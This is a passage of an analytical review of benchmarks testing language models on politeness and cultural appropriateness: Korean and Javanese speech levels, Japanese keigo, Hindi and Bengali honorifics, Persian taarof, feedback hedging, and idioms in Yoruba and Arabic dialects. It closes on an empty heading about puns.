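Jeong and colleagues report averages of 0.66 for *hapsyo*, 0.55 for *haeyo* and 0.87 for *hae*. But the 11 scores they list average 0.65, 0.47 and 0.85, so *haeyo* is even weaker than they report.

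They report that models frequently confuse *haeyo* with *hapsyo*. The table suggests that different models default to different polite levels. Claude Haiku 4.5 was much better at *haeyo*, while Llama 3.3 and Solar Pro 3 were much better at *hapsyo*. Eight of the 11 models did best at *hae*, perhaps because an instruction to drop politeness altogether is clearer than one to be polite in one way and not another.

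The five models built in Korea did worse on *haeyo* than the other six, averaging 0.27 compared with 0.64. Several of the Korean models are small, though, so this isn't a fair comparison of national expertise.

The all-or-nothing rule makes these scores look worse than many of the replies would sound. If a model gets each sentence right nine times out of ten, a five-sentence reply passes only 59% of the time. A driver might not notice a single *hapsyo* ending among four *haeyo* ones. Jeong and colleagues describe *hapsyo* as suitable for greetings and safety alerts, and *haeyo* for routine tasks such as navigation. A good assistant might therefore do well to switch from *haeyo* to *hapsyo* to warn of a brake failure, but this test would count a switch within one reply as an error.

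The test also can't show whether a model drifts over a conversation, because the researchers supplied the earlier answers in the longer dialogues and scored only the next reply.

### What the last syllable can settle

Jeong and colleagues first prompted other language models to score the replies, but these LLM judges confused *haeyo* and *hapsyo* much as the tested models had. So the researchers added a check of sentence endings. One model splits the reply into sentences, and a program looks at how each one ends. *Haeyo* sentences typically end in *-yo*, and *hapsyo* sentences in *-da*, *-kka* or *-o*. If any sentence has an ending that belongs only to another level, the reply fails at once. Three LLM judges decide on the remaining replies by majority vote.

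The rule raised the eight candidate judges' average agreement with human annotators from 0.69 to 0.94. The gain was largest for *hapsyo*, where agreement rose from 0.56 to 0.97. Without the rule, three of the eight agreed with the humans on only 39% of the *hapsyo* examples. A judge that accepted every reply would have got the same score, because the humans accepted 21 of the 54. Those three judges were probably treating any polite ending as the formal one.

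The researchers added the rule after seeing the judges fail during calibration, and they measured its success against the same human reference set, so the 0.94 figure is slightly high. But the rule comes from Korean grammar rather than from tuning on those examples, so it should work well on new ones. The researchers' list of *hae* endings also includes *-da* and *-kka*, so the judges can't tell *hae* from *hapsyo* by the last syllable alone and have to read the rest of the verb. The rule would not work in Javanese, where a sentence can have the right suffix but use a word for "hair" from the wrong politeness level.

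### The people behind the reference set

The human judgements came from 27 annotators, including some of the researchers, who worked under the same blind conditions as the others. Three annotators judged each reply independently and had to write a short reason for every decision, so that the researchers could later check whether it was valid.

The first round covered 1,908 items. Annotators disagreed on 696 of them, more than a third, and follow-up interviews showed that this was mainly because the criteria were vague, not because the replies were especially hard to judge. Jeong and colleagues discarded all the items affected by the unclear criteria, rewrote the guidelines, asked annotators for fuller reasons and ran a second round of 1,200. The final reference set contains 803 replies, each labelled by majority vote.

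The annotators agreed well on honorifics. Jeong and colleagues measured this with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.95 for *hae*, 0.80 for *haeyo* and 0.65 for *hapsyo*, compared with 0.33 for whether the assistant asked for clarification when it should have. The annotators still disagreed on 14 of the 54 *hapsyo* replies.

Agreement was probably high because the annotators only had to check that a reply kept to a named politeness level, and they could see whether a sentence ended in *-yo*. Nobody asked them to judge whether *-yo* is the right way to address a sixty-year-old whose engine has just overheated, which isn't visible in the text.

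LoCar measures whether a model keeps to an assigned politeness level, not whether it can choose the right one. The researchers assigned levels at random, so a reply in *hae* to a BMW owner who is a complete stranger counts as a success whenever the instruction was *hae*. A model that refused to use that level would score zero. This is a sensible test for a carmaker, which will choose the assistant's voice itself and wants a model that keeps to it. But it doesn't show how a general chatbot will address a user who has given no instructions. The same limit applies to the honorifics tasks in *KITE* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025), which check whether models can switch between polite and casual Korean on request.

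### Choosing a level in Javanese

Farhansyah and colleagues tested the choice of level and also whether models could recognise the four Javanese levels. For recognition, they used 4,024 labelled sentences, mostly from a dictionary of Javanese speech levels. GPT-4o labelled 53.5% correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.7%. A small Javanese model trained on part of the collection reached 95.65% on the rest, and a program that looked words up in a dictionary reached 88.37%. Most of the information about a sentence's level is therefore in the individual words, and the large models of 2024 hadn't learned enough of them.

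GPT-4o correctly labelled 91% of the *ngoko* sentences but none of the *ngoko alus* sentences. It labelled 44% of the *ngoko alus* sentences as *krama alus*, 31% as *ngoko* and 24% as *krama*. Honorific words such as *dhahar*, which occur in both *ngoko alus* and *krama alus*, may have led it to label the whole sentence as formal.

To test the choice of level, the researchers wrote 160 situations, each with two speakers, their roles and a sentence of context. In one, a grandchild hands a grandmother her glasses. The grandchild should use *krama alus*, and the grandmother can answer in *ngoko*. Seven models each wrote one line for each speaker, and the small trained model classified each line by level.

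The models chose the expected level in 41 to 49% of the situations for the first speaker and 55 to 60% for the second. *Ngoko* was the expected level in 69 of the 160 situations for the first speaker and 97 for the second, so a model that always wrote *ngoko* would have scored 43% and 61%, close to GPT-4o's 43% and 60%. Scores were probably higher for the second speaker only because *ngoko* was right more often, and the results give little sign that the models used the speakers' status at all. Adding a guide to the four levels to the prompt made no consistent difference, and Gemini's score for the first speaker fell from 46% to 43%.

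Some of the printed replies contain more than one fault. For the two friends discussing a father's meal, an Indonesian model wrote *Apa sing dimakan bapakmu dina iki?* ("What did your father eat today?"). *Dimakan* is Indonesian, and the sentence should have used an honorific verb for the father. In another reply, a teacher uses the polite words *nggih* ("yes") and *sampeyan* ("you") with a student, then switches to the informal *mangan* ("eat").

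The automatic classifier was trained on tidy textbook sentences and may misjudge muddled ones like these, and no panel of native speakers rated the conversations. Each situation also has only one level marked correct, although Javanese families differ in how formally grandchildren speak. Neither problem makes it likely that the models actually performed well. The stronger objection is that the models all date from 2024 or early 2025. Aji and Cohn included a newer one, Gemini 2.5, in tests with matching questions in *krama* and *ngoko*. Every model they tested did better in *ngoko*, but those tests measure comprehension, reasoning and translation, not which level a model would choose.

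### *Keigo* in business email

Recent tests of Japanese have concentrated on email, where the conventions are strict and the relationship is usually clear from the first line. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) compared Japanese versions of English business emails that a model produced from three kinds of prompt: a plain request to translate, a request that described the audience, and a request with detailed instructions.

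Much of the grammar was right even with the plain request. The model dropped nearly all personal pronouns, as Japanese writers do, and used the honorific passive to make requests less imposing. But it used first names, as in English, and only added *-san* or *-sama*, whereas a Japanese employee would address a supervisor by family name and job title. When the prompt described the audience, the model switched to family names but still used the general suffixes. Detailed instructions also improved an email asking for a later deadline. The model added *watashi no kakunin-busoku* ("my failure to check properly"), so that the writer accepted some blame before asking the favour.

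This suggests that verb endings may no longer be the main difficulty for a capable model writing Japanese, at least when the English source makes the situation clear. An email to "Kenji-sama" can have flawless *keigo* in every verb and still look like a translation. However, *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, attributes over-casual Japanese and misapplied *keigo* in translations to the lack of honorifics in English grammar, which leaves the translator to choose a politeness level.

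In a newer benchmark, models write the emails themselves. In *JaSocial*, an early paper on the benchmark, Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues point out that a writer needs different *keigo* for a superior, a colleague and a subordinate, and that people differ in what they will tolerate. The full version, *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation* (2026), has human-annotated emails for six relationships of social status. An automated method scores each model's email for contextual appropriateness, based on the relationship, the email's purpose and its honorifics. This comes much closer than LoCar to testing how models choose honorifics. However, a real superior may be more relaxed than the scoring rules, or much stricter.

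Braun tried to isolate the choice of politeness level with 56 pairs of situations that were meant to differ only in the relationship between the people involved. A small Japanese model changed its preferred wording in 93% of the pairs, but it preferred the correct wording in only 55% of the situations on one side of the pairs and 34% on the other. These figures can't all be right, because the two accuracies can differ by at most seven points if the preference changes in 93% of pairs. The study is weak evidence either way, since it tested one small model on items from a single author.

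### Who gets an honorific in Hindi and Bengali

A chatbot also shows respect, or fails to, when it talks about other people. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Hindi and Bengali, starting with the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language about individual people, gods, animals and fictional characters. GPT-4o labelled the pronouns and verbs. In a check of 100 articles per language, its labels matched those of native speakers 93% of the time in Hindi and 85% in Bengali.

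Honorific forms appeared in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones. Famous people and gods usually received them, while villains, children and foreigners received them less often. Gender mattered much more in Hindi. The paper's ratios imply that about 82% of men but 68% of women received honorifics in Hindi, compared with 88% and 85% in Bengali. Malala Yousafzai, for instance, gets an honorific in Bengali but not in Hindi. The Hindi gap persisted in a statistical model that controlled for fame, age and cultural origin.

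Mukherjee and colleagues then had six language models write short paragraphs about people with given characteristics, either directly in Hindi or Bengali, or first in English and then in translation. The models' use of honorifics didn't always match Wikipedia's. GPT-4o made weaker distinctions by fame, age and gender when the prompt left out the person's name. When it translated its own English paragraphs about named people into Hindi, it used honorifics only 56.1% of the time, well below the rate in Hindi or Bengali Wikipedia. English "she" doesn't mark respect, so the model had to select a Hindi form for each person, and it often used the lower one.

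The paper also reports that most models used more honorifics in Bengali than Wikipedia does, which would be excessively polite. This finding is less certain because the paper swaps Wikipedia's Hindi and Bengali percentages when comparing them with the models. The correct Bengali figure is higher, so some of the excess may disappear.

Wikipedia is a doubtful standard for honorifics. A model that matched it perfectly in Hindi would use honorific forms for women less often than for men, and a Hindi-speaking rater could fairly call that inappropriate, however common it is. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked a few native speakers which form they would use in a Wikipedia-style article, their choices differed from both Wikipedia's and GPT-4o's. The speakers also disagreed with one another, sometimes about the same person.

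## Polite replies that break a local custom

At the end of a ride in Iran, the taxi driver waves away the fare and says, "Be my guest this time." A passenger from elsewhere might answer, "That's very kind, thank you so much!" This reply would be polite in English, but the driver's offer is a ritual one, and under the Persian custom of *taarof* the passenger should decline it and insist on paying. Better grammar or a more respectful form of address would not help, because the mistake is accepting the offer.

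*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses this scene to introduce TaarofBench, a test of whether language models can follow the custom. In taarof, people often say something other than what they mean, and both sides know it. The custom covers much more than fares. Hosts repeat an offer after the guest declines it, people giving presents call them trifles, and people who receive a compliment play it down.

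### How TaarofBench encodes a scene

Sadr and colleagues write each scenario as a set of six items:

I = {E, R<sub>u</sub>, R<sub>m</sub>, C, U, A<sub>exp</sub>}

Each scenario specifies a place, the roles of the user and the model, some background, what the user says, and the response that custom calls for. In one scenario, set in an office in Iran, the user is the boss and the model is an employee. The boss gets up to pour coffee and asks, "Do you want some coffee?" The employee should decline at first. The prompt includes everything except the expected response, and the model writes the employee's next line. Another model, GPT-4, then labels that line as meeting the expectation or not.

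The expectations come from 15 academic and cultural references, in which the researchers found 30 types of taarof. They wrote 150 scenarios by hand, and GPT-4 produced two variations of each, with different places and roles, for a total of 450. The figure of 150 is from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 100, which doesn't fit the total. Five native speakers reviewed the scenarios but missed an error in one, where a professor at an Iranian university invites his students to Thanksgiving dinner.

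In about 30% of the scenarios, taarof would be out of place. In one, an employee brings a traditional drink from their own culture to a meeting and offers some to the CEO, who should accept because a refusal could seem disrespectful. This scene and the coffee scene both involve a drink offered at work, but a model that had learned to refuse everything would fail this one. Similarly, a guest who has declined chocolate a couple of times and then hears "I won't take no for an answer" should take a piece.

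In TaarofBench, the model writes only one line, although taarof is an exchange. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes the full ritual for food as three offers, in which the guest refuses the first two and accepts the third. TaarofBench can therefore show whether a model refuses the first offer, but not whether it would accept the third.

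The model also always plays a human, sometimes in situations that a chatbot speaking for itself would never face, such as paying a taxi fare. A chatbot would need taarof when it drafts a message for an Iranian user, when someone compliments it, or when a user responds to an offer of help with "no, don't trouble yourself" and may not mean it. Whether Iranians want a chatbot to take part in taarof is a separate question.

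### Scores close to a foreigner's

Sadr and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the small open model Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (people with a family connection to the language) and 11 non-Iranians. The table shows how often each group gave the expected response.

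| Who responded | Custom calls for taarof | Taarof is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34 to 42% | 76 to 93% |

The models' high scores in the last column are little evidence that they understand taarof, because someone who had never heard of it and took every offer at face value would get most of those scenarios right. The scenarios in the other column are a better test, and on those the best model, Llama 3, scored 41.7%, about the same as the non-Iranians.

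Many of the non-Iranians' mistakes were polite by their own standards. One participant had to answer a friend who said, "No, it's better to come to my home." Custom called for him to insist on his own invitation, but he agreed to go to the friend's home this time and host the next, explaining that he didn't want to seem rude. Another took the chocolate scenario literally and wrote, "Excuse me? I said no!"

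The native speakers' score fits 180 correct answers out of 220, so people who know the custom well failed on 40. Some of those may be slips, but the answer key is also open to dispute. In one scenario, a boss suggests that the team go out for sushi, and the employee is allergic to seafood. Under the answer key, the employee should avoid direct requests or keep quiet about dietary needs at first, though plenty of Iranians would presumably mention the allergy.

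The models did best on gifts, perhaps because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also include refusing a gift at first, so the pattern probably appeared often in the training data. They did worst on requests and compliments. The models also did better when the user's role was a woman. In 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender, GPT-4o gave the expected response to women 43.6% of the time and to men 30.9%.

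Some replies that count as successes are worse than failures. In one scene, a female colleague offers to share her lunch, and GPT-4o declines, as taarof requires, but explains that sharing food would be inappropriate in Iran, "especially given our genders". The custom there is the same for men and women, and a simple "no, please, you eat" would have been enough. A yes-or-no check on whether the reply declined the offer misses that the explanation is insulting.

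*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises TaarofBench for covering only one kind of interaction, when cultural alignment involves far more than politeness conventions. That criticism is fair if someone treats the scores as a measure of general knowledge of Iran. But the narrow scope is useful for judging politeness, because the test isolates one thing a courteous reply can get wrong.

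All five models date from 2024, and their successors may well do better. The closest recent evidence comes from *TARAZ* (2026), which tested 15 models on short-answer questions in Persian. GPT-5 and Claude Opus did best on two of its three sets of questions. Every model did poorly on the third, which covers Iranian social norms but doesn't specifically test taarof.

### What the politeness classifier passed

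The central result of TaarofBench is that replies can be classified as polite without meeting Persian expectations. Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an open-source Intel program that sorts text into four classes of politeness. It labelled 84.5% of the replies "polite" or "somewhat polite", but only 41.7% met Persian expectations.

The paper's wording makes it easy to misread the second percentage as a share of the polite replies. Both percentages fit the same 290 replies to scenarios that call for taarof, of which 245 passed the classifier and 121 met the expectation. The other 169 replies broke the custom, and only 45 replies failed the classifier, so at least 124 of the 245 that passed, or just over half, were polite but inappropriate.

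In the printed examples, Llama 3 plays a person in ordinary situations. When a colleague offers some lunch, the model thanks him and says it would love to try some. When a classmate praises the person's handwriting, the model replies with a line about having practised a lot. When a friend offers to watch the person's child at the playground because the person's hands are full, the model accepts at once. All three replies would be fine in an American office or park.

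This comparison may be unfair to the classifier, because Polite Guard grades wording and the wording is polite. An Iranian who saw only "I'd love to try some", without knowing who had offered what, would probably call it polite too. The result shows less about a Western bias in the program than about the limits of any measure that looks for thanks, hedges and friendly adjectives. Those features can appear in both acceptances and refusals, and taarof depends on which one the speaker gives.

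This is also why the mistake differs from the bank's *go-kurō-sama*, where a thank-you was fitting and only the phrase was wrong. The taxi passenger expressed gratitude perfectly, but gratitude was the wrong response. A developer can't fix this by adding more polite phrases, because a longer and more touching thank-you is still an acceptance.

### Prompting in Persian and training on taarof

All five models did better when the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6% in scenarios where taarof was expected. GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0.

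The English prompts had said that the scene took place in Iran. When the researchers removed the country, the three larger models did about as well as before, although Llama 3 lost 11.7 points. So the larger models had learned a good deal about taarof, but mentioning Iran in an English prompt hardly improved their scores, whereas prompting them in Persian did. The lower English scores are relevant to a foreigner who wants help with an English email to Tehran, or to an Iranian abroad who chats in English.

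Extra training on Persian text didn't help. Dorna scored 40.7% with the English prompts, a point below the Llama 3 it was built from. Sakhaeirad and colleagues tested its successor, Dorna2, along with six other small models, on pairs of scenarios in which somebody either follows a Persian custom or breaks it. In one pair, a person either stands up when elders arrive or stays seated for comfort. Dorna2 accepted 91% of the proper behaviour but rejected only 30% of the violations. Llama 3.1, the model it was built from, accepted 63% and rejected 73%. Dorna2 seems mainly to have become more likely to accept anything that sounds Persian.

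Training on taarof itself worked much better. Sadr and colleagues set aside 105 scenarios for testing and used two methods to train Llama 3 on 532 labelled replies to the remaining scenarios. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model good replies to imitate, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows it a good and a bad reply to the same scenario and trains it to favour the good one. Of the 78 test scenarios that called for taarof, the original model got 29 right, the supervised version 46 and the DPO version 62 (79.5%, close to the native speakers' score). Both trained versions also improved slightly on the 27 scenarios where taarof was out of place, so they had not simply learned to refuse everything.

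Adding twelve worked examples to the prompt, without any training, raised the score to 57.6%. This was only one scenario short of supervised fine-tuning, so a developer who wants a quick improvement might start with the examples.

The near-native score needs some caution because the native speakers answered from experience, while the model was trained on replies that followed the researchers' own expectations, including many for the same types of taarof. It could match the native speakers on this test and still sound odd to them, as one of the DPO version's successful replies suggests. When a friend at a cinema offers to pay for the popcorn, the model insists on paying because "You're a guest in our home". Insisting is the right response, but the reason doesn't fit a cinema.

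### Feedback that readers preferred

Participants in the TaarofBench study responded to the scenes themselves, while Zhao and Hawkins asked readers which of two replies they preferred. The readers' preferences posed a problem for anyone who wants models to be polite in the way people are.

In the scenarios, someone asks for an opinion on something such as a poem or a presentation. Each scenario states what the speaker really thinks, from zero to three hearts, and usually whether the speaker wants to be informative, make the other person feel good, or both. The first experiment offered eight fixed answers, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible". People who want to be both kind and honest about a terrible performance tend to choose "It wasn't terrible", and the best large models did too. GPT-4o's choices correlated with people's at 0.75, compared with 0.11 for the small Llama 3.1 8B.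 But when the only goal was to inform, people often said the work was bad, while models sometimes still softened their answers.

In the second experiment, 156 people in the United States and Britain wrote their own replies, and so did GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Then 156 raters from the same two countries compared human and model replies to the same scenario. They preferred the model's reply in 66% of trials. The preference was strongest when the goal was to inform, at 72%, and weakest when the scenario stated no goal, at about 58%.

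Zhao and Hawkins then labelled the politeness strategies in every reply, using Brown and Levinson's categories. Both people and models gave more compliments and showed more interest as the rating rose. People also dropped hedges and other distancing phrases when they liked the work, whereas the models kept more of them. In one printed pair, the speaker gives a poem two hearts out of three and wants to be informative. The human reply is "I think your poem has merit and it's pretty good." The model wrote that it liked most of the poem but that there was "definitely room for improvement in a few places". Both replies are honest, but the poet would probably guess a lower rating from the model's.

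The overuse of distance is real but looks fairly small. Zhao and Hawkins compared the mix of strategies in human and model replies with a measure that is zero when two mixes are identical. The result was 0.023, where chance alone would give about 0.006, though an overall figure can understate a difference that is concentrated in the favourable reviews. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the first round of labelling, and their labels for the same replies differed by 0.045 on this measure. The researchers then checked every label by hand and corrected the mistakes. The finding depends heavily on those corrections because the difference between human and model replies is smaller than the disagreement between the two labellers.

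Language models often drop their polite distance when they refuse requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 90% of refusals were explicit, none of the models hedged, and only 3% of refusals opened with an explanation to soften them. Brown and Levinson would predict roughly the opposite pattern across praise and refusals, since a refusal threatens the hearer's face much more than praise does.

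### Can a preferred reply be inappropriate?

It clearly can if the raters come from outside the culture. Americans comparing the two answers to the taxi driver might well prefer the thank-you, and a chatbot trained on their choices would learn to accept the free ride. Zhao and Hawkins studied the harder case, in which the raters belong to much the same community as the people who wrote the human replies.

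The argument for trusting the raters is that if appropriateness means fitting what a community expects, its members' reactions are the best evidence of it, and a count of hedges can't outweigh them. The count only shows that models write differently from 156 people who typed what they imagined somebody would say. Many people are clumsy at giving feedback, so a reply can differ from theirs and still be appropriate, just as an unusually good letter of condolence can.

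The raters also paid attention to the scenario, though Zhao and Hawkins suspect that they may have ignored the hearts and the goal and picked whichever reply sounded nicer. In separate comparisons, the raters usually preferred a reply written for the stated number of hearts to one written for a different number, 71% of the time for human replies and 76% for model replies. They did nearly as well at matching replies to goals.

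The 66% figure doesn't show that the raters liked the distance. The mix of politeness strategies did not differ significantly between the replies they chose and those they rejected, and a program trained to predict their choices from the text was right only about 54% of the time. Zhao and Hawkins say they don't know what drove the preference. The raters may have chosen the models' replies for their smoother or more specific sentences, in which case the extra hedges could still be a fault worth removing.

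The raters were also bystanders. They chose between two sentences about a stranger's poem and moved on, while a user may get feedback from the same chatbot every day. Zhao and Hawkins argue that people may take hedged praise as more negative than the speaker intended, and that constant formality can make communication feel detached and harm the relationship. They didn't measure either effect, but there is a plausible mechanism. A hedge is informative only if the speaker sometimes leaves it out. If a writing assistant says every draft has room for improvement, its user will either conclude that all the drafts are mediocre or learn to ignore the comment and so miss the warning when a draft is poor.

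A reserved friend's "not bad" can be high praise to somebody who has known him for twenty years, and users might learn to read a chatbot in the same way. For a single piece of feedback, the raters' preference is better evidence than a theory of how people ought to hedge. For a chatbot that somebody consults daily, that preference is much weaker evidence. A better test would be to give one group of users the hedged style and another the warmer one for a few weeks, then ask both groups how good they think their work is.

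## Idioms, proverbs and jokes

Idioms and jokes are not meant literally. Researchers mostly test whether models interpret them correctly, and the best models now usually do. But people rating a chat reply also react to whether the model took a phrase figuratively when the user meant it that way, whether it matched the user's tone, and whether any idiom it used sounded natural or forced and dated. A failure at any of these can lead to a low score.

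### Fish or crab?

Yoruba speakers can ask how something turned out by saying *eja n bakan?*, roughly "fish or crab?", where fish is the good outcome. A student in Ibadan might paste a long English email from a university in Leeds into a chat and type only that question.

To answer, the model needs both the idiom's meaning, which concerns success or failure, and the context, because a cook could use the same words to ask what a customer wants with a meal. The pasted email shows that the student means the idiom. A model that ignored the email might compare types of seafood instead.

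If the email offers her a place, a good reply could open with *Eja ni o!* ("It's fish!"), congratulate her and give the deadline for accepting. A tone-deaf reply might explain in flawless Yoruba that she has used a traditional idiom about the outcome of a matter, then report that the outcome of the application is positive. Both statements would be correct, but too formal for a question she asked as if to a friend. If the university has rejected her, "it's crab" would probably sound flippant, and a plain, kind sentence would be better.

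To use the idiom unprompted, an assistant must also judge whether it suits the occasion and the reader. When the student mentions a month later that she is back from her visa interview, *eja n bakan?* could be a warm way to ask how it went. In a reminder about unpaid fees it would be badly out of place, and an assistant that put a proverb in every message would soon sound like an outsider reciting stock phrases. An expression that a grandmother uses daily may also sound quaint to a nineteen-year-old.

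### Knowing the meaning and noticing the use

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding and noticing with 2,278 idioms, including *eja n bakan?*, from 18 languages and dialects. Native speakers chose idioms in common use and wrote a sentence using each one figuratively. Where the words also made literal sense, they wrote another sentence using the idiom literally.

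GPT-5 drafted matching three-line dialogues that ended with the idiom, along with the answer options. The native speakers then revised these drafts so that the dialogue sounded natural, the tone and vocabulary suited each character, and the idiom fitted the context. In Emirati Arabic, Yoruba and Minangkabau (a language of Sumatra), the drafts were almost unusable, so the annotators rewrote nearly everything.

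Nine models read the sentences and dialogues and chose each phrase's meaning from four options: the true figurative meaning, the true literal meaning, and a false version of each. Random guessing would score 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 75.5%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 74.4% and the open model Gemma 3 at 71.0%. The table shows results for 12 of the languages.

| Language | Idioms with a literal use | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
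|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 100% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Japanese | 95% | 65.4% | 70.8% |
| Russian | 98% | 63.1% | 67.1% |
| Arabic (Emirati) | 98% | 87.1% | 83.6% |
| Indonesian | 53% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| Vietnamese | 0% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Arabic (Egyptian) | 84% | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| Arabic (Moroccan) | 94% | 70.2% | 64.8% |
| Kannada | 100% | 88.7% | 87.8% |
| Kazakh | 100% | 63.8% | 63.5% |
| Minangkabau | 49% | 73.2% | 85.9% |
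| Yoruba | 33% | 52.2% | 79.5% |

Almheiri and colleagues group languages by how much digital text and support they have. Gemini and Gemma 3 both did better in the medium-resource group (Emirati Arabic, Indonesian and Vietnamese) than in the high-resource group (Chinese, Japanese and Russian). The mix of questions probably explains much of this, because the models did far worse on literal uses and the Vietnamese questions include none. On figurative uses alone, Gemini scored 98.6% in the high group, 99.2% in the medium group and 94.8% in the low group, which contains the other 12 languages. Scarce data lowered Gemma 3's scores more, from 96.9% on figurative uses in the high group to 76.4% in the low group.

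On literal uses, Gemini scored 50.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 53.2%, and both lean towards the figurative reading. When Gemini was given an idiom without context and only its literal and figurative meanings as options, it chose the figurative one 89.7% of the time. That is a sensible default, but the literal contexts in the test were clear enough for people. Native speakers of nine languages answered questions on a tenth of the idioms and got 97% of the figurative uses and 89% of the literal ones right. On the same questions, Gemini got 95% of the figurative uses and 59% of the literal ones right. In Russian, people got 98% of the literal uses right and Gemini got 30%.

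Some literal questions are hard for reasons unrelated to noticing the literal meaning. For one Yoruba dialogue about food, the correct option is that the speaker is asking whether the meal will be eaten with fish or crab, and a wrong option is that the speaker is asking whether the customer likes crab or fish. The options were also written to fit the dialogues and sometimes match the sentences poorly, especially in Japanese, where human speakers scored 100% on the dialogues but only 78% on the sentences. This mismatch weakens the finding that conversation helps models, which averaged 59% on dialogues and 54% on sentences.

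Gemini's 96.4% on all figurative uses is more informative for judging a chatbot than its overall 75.5%. Nearly half the test consists of literal uses, but someone who types *eja n bakan?* to an assistant seldom means it literally.

### Picking the right idiom

Choosing an idiom is harder for models than understanding one. Attia, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Understanding*, tested 22 models on 150 Egyptian idioms. In one task, the models picked the correct explanation of an idiom from two options. In another, they picked which of two idioms belonged in a sentence. They averaged 78.5% on explanations and 64.5% on choosing the idiom, and guessing would score 50% on either task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best at choosing, scored 95% on explanations and 85% on choosing.

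Part of the 14-point drop may come from differences in the wrong answer options. GPT-4.1 wrote the false explanations, while a native speaker picked the wrong idioms, which may have been harder to rule out.

Proverbs give clearer evidence of the gap between understanding an expression and using it correctly, because people quote them almost word for word. On average, the models chose the right explanation for 86.6% of the Arabic proverbs but supplied the missing last word for only 10.7%, compared with 75.4% in English. The Arabic proverbs come from 20 varieties of the language, so some answers marked wrong may be wordings used in another country.

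Native speakers don't always agree on whether an idiom or proverb is positive, negative or neutral. When three Egyptians labelled 150 idioms and 198 proverbs this way, all three agreed on 104 of the idioms and 105 of the proverbs. If an assistant uses an idiom as praise, some raters may therefore not read it as praise.

The idioms came from a book published in 1949. Attia and colleagues used the more familiar ones for these tasks, which excluded most of the dated idioms but left open whether a model can tell which idioms are dated. None of the tasks involved judging whether a sentence needed an idiom.

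### Right meaning, wrong tone

In *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026), models answer 31 questions in their own words. Native Saudi experts wrote the questions in Saudi dialect, and most are about what an expression means. One concerns *Allah yibayyid wajhak*, literally "may God whiten your face", which expresses high praise or thanks and does not refer to skin colour. In another, the user has quarrelled with someone who left saying *yisir khair*, roughly "it'll turn out fine", and wants to know whether to feel relieved. A few are about how to reply, for example to a friend who complains that nobody told him the user was in hospital.

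Before seeing any model's answer, the experts split the correct one into separate points and gave each a weight. Scorers then marked each point as present or absent and deducted marks for errors that the model had introduced:

Score = 100 × (points earned − penalties) / maximum points

Under this rule, a reply that earns 12 of 30 possible points but loses 18 for errors scores −20%, so a misleading answer scores worse than no answer.

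Kimi K3 averaged 53.1%, GPT-5.6 52.6%, Gemini 3.7 50.7% and Claude Opus 5 42.7%. There were only 31 questions and scores varied widely, so the differences among the top three are too small to be meaningful. The experts also rewrote or discarded any question that a model answered perfectly in a trial, so the low averages don't show how well the models handle ordinary Saudi conversation.

The scorers recorded 466 errors in nine categories.

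| Category | What it covers | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous framing | Wrong register, or a misleading account that isn't outright false | 174 |
| Omission | Leaving out an essential part of the answer | 84 |
| Irrelevant addition | Unrequested material that doesn't help | 63 |
| Hallucination | An invented meaning, origin or term | 52 |
| Formatting | Layout that makes the answer harder to read | 47 |
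| Language mixing | Drifting into English or Standard Arabic | 21 |
| Cultural misattribution | Crediting the wrong region or community | 16 |
| Instruction violation | Not doing what the user asked | 8 |
| Rendering failure | Garbled text | 1 |

Misframing made up 174 of the errors (37.3%), and invention only 11.2%. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues illustrate misframing with a Saudi idiom explained in perfect Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official documents. The tone-deaf answer to the student in Ibadan has much the same fault. However, the paper's definitions class drifting into Standard Arabic as language mixing, which accounts for just 21 errors. The 174 cases are therefore not a count of correct but overly formal explanations, though they do support the broader claim that these models distorted an expression's tone or importance more often than they made up its meaning.

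The less common errors often lowered scores more. Answers with negative scores typically contained an invention or a misattribution on a crucial point. GPT-5.6 had only six inventions, but it also had the lowest single score, −44.8%, on a question about a traditional kind of men's footwear.

Misframing also depends more than any other category on the scorer's judgement, and the researchers have not yet measured how well scorers agree. People can disagree even about what a proverb means. Both this benchmark and the Egyptian study include the advice not to sell water in the water-sellers' quarter. Attia and colleagues read it as a warning against trying to outsmart experts, whereas the Saudi answer is about selling people what they already have. A model that learned the Egyptian reading might lose marks with a Saudi scorer.

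### Puns in translated emails

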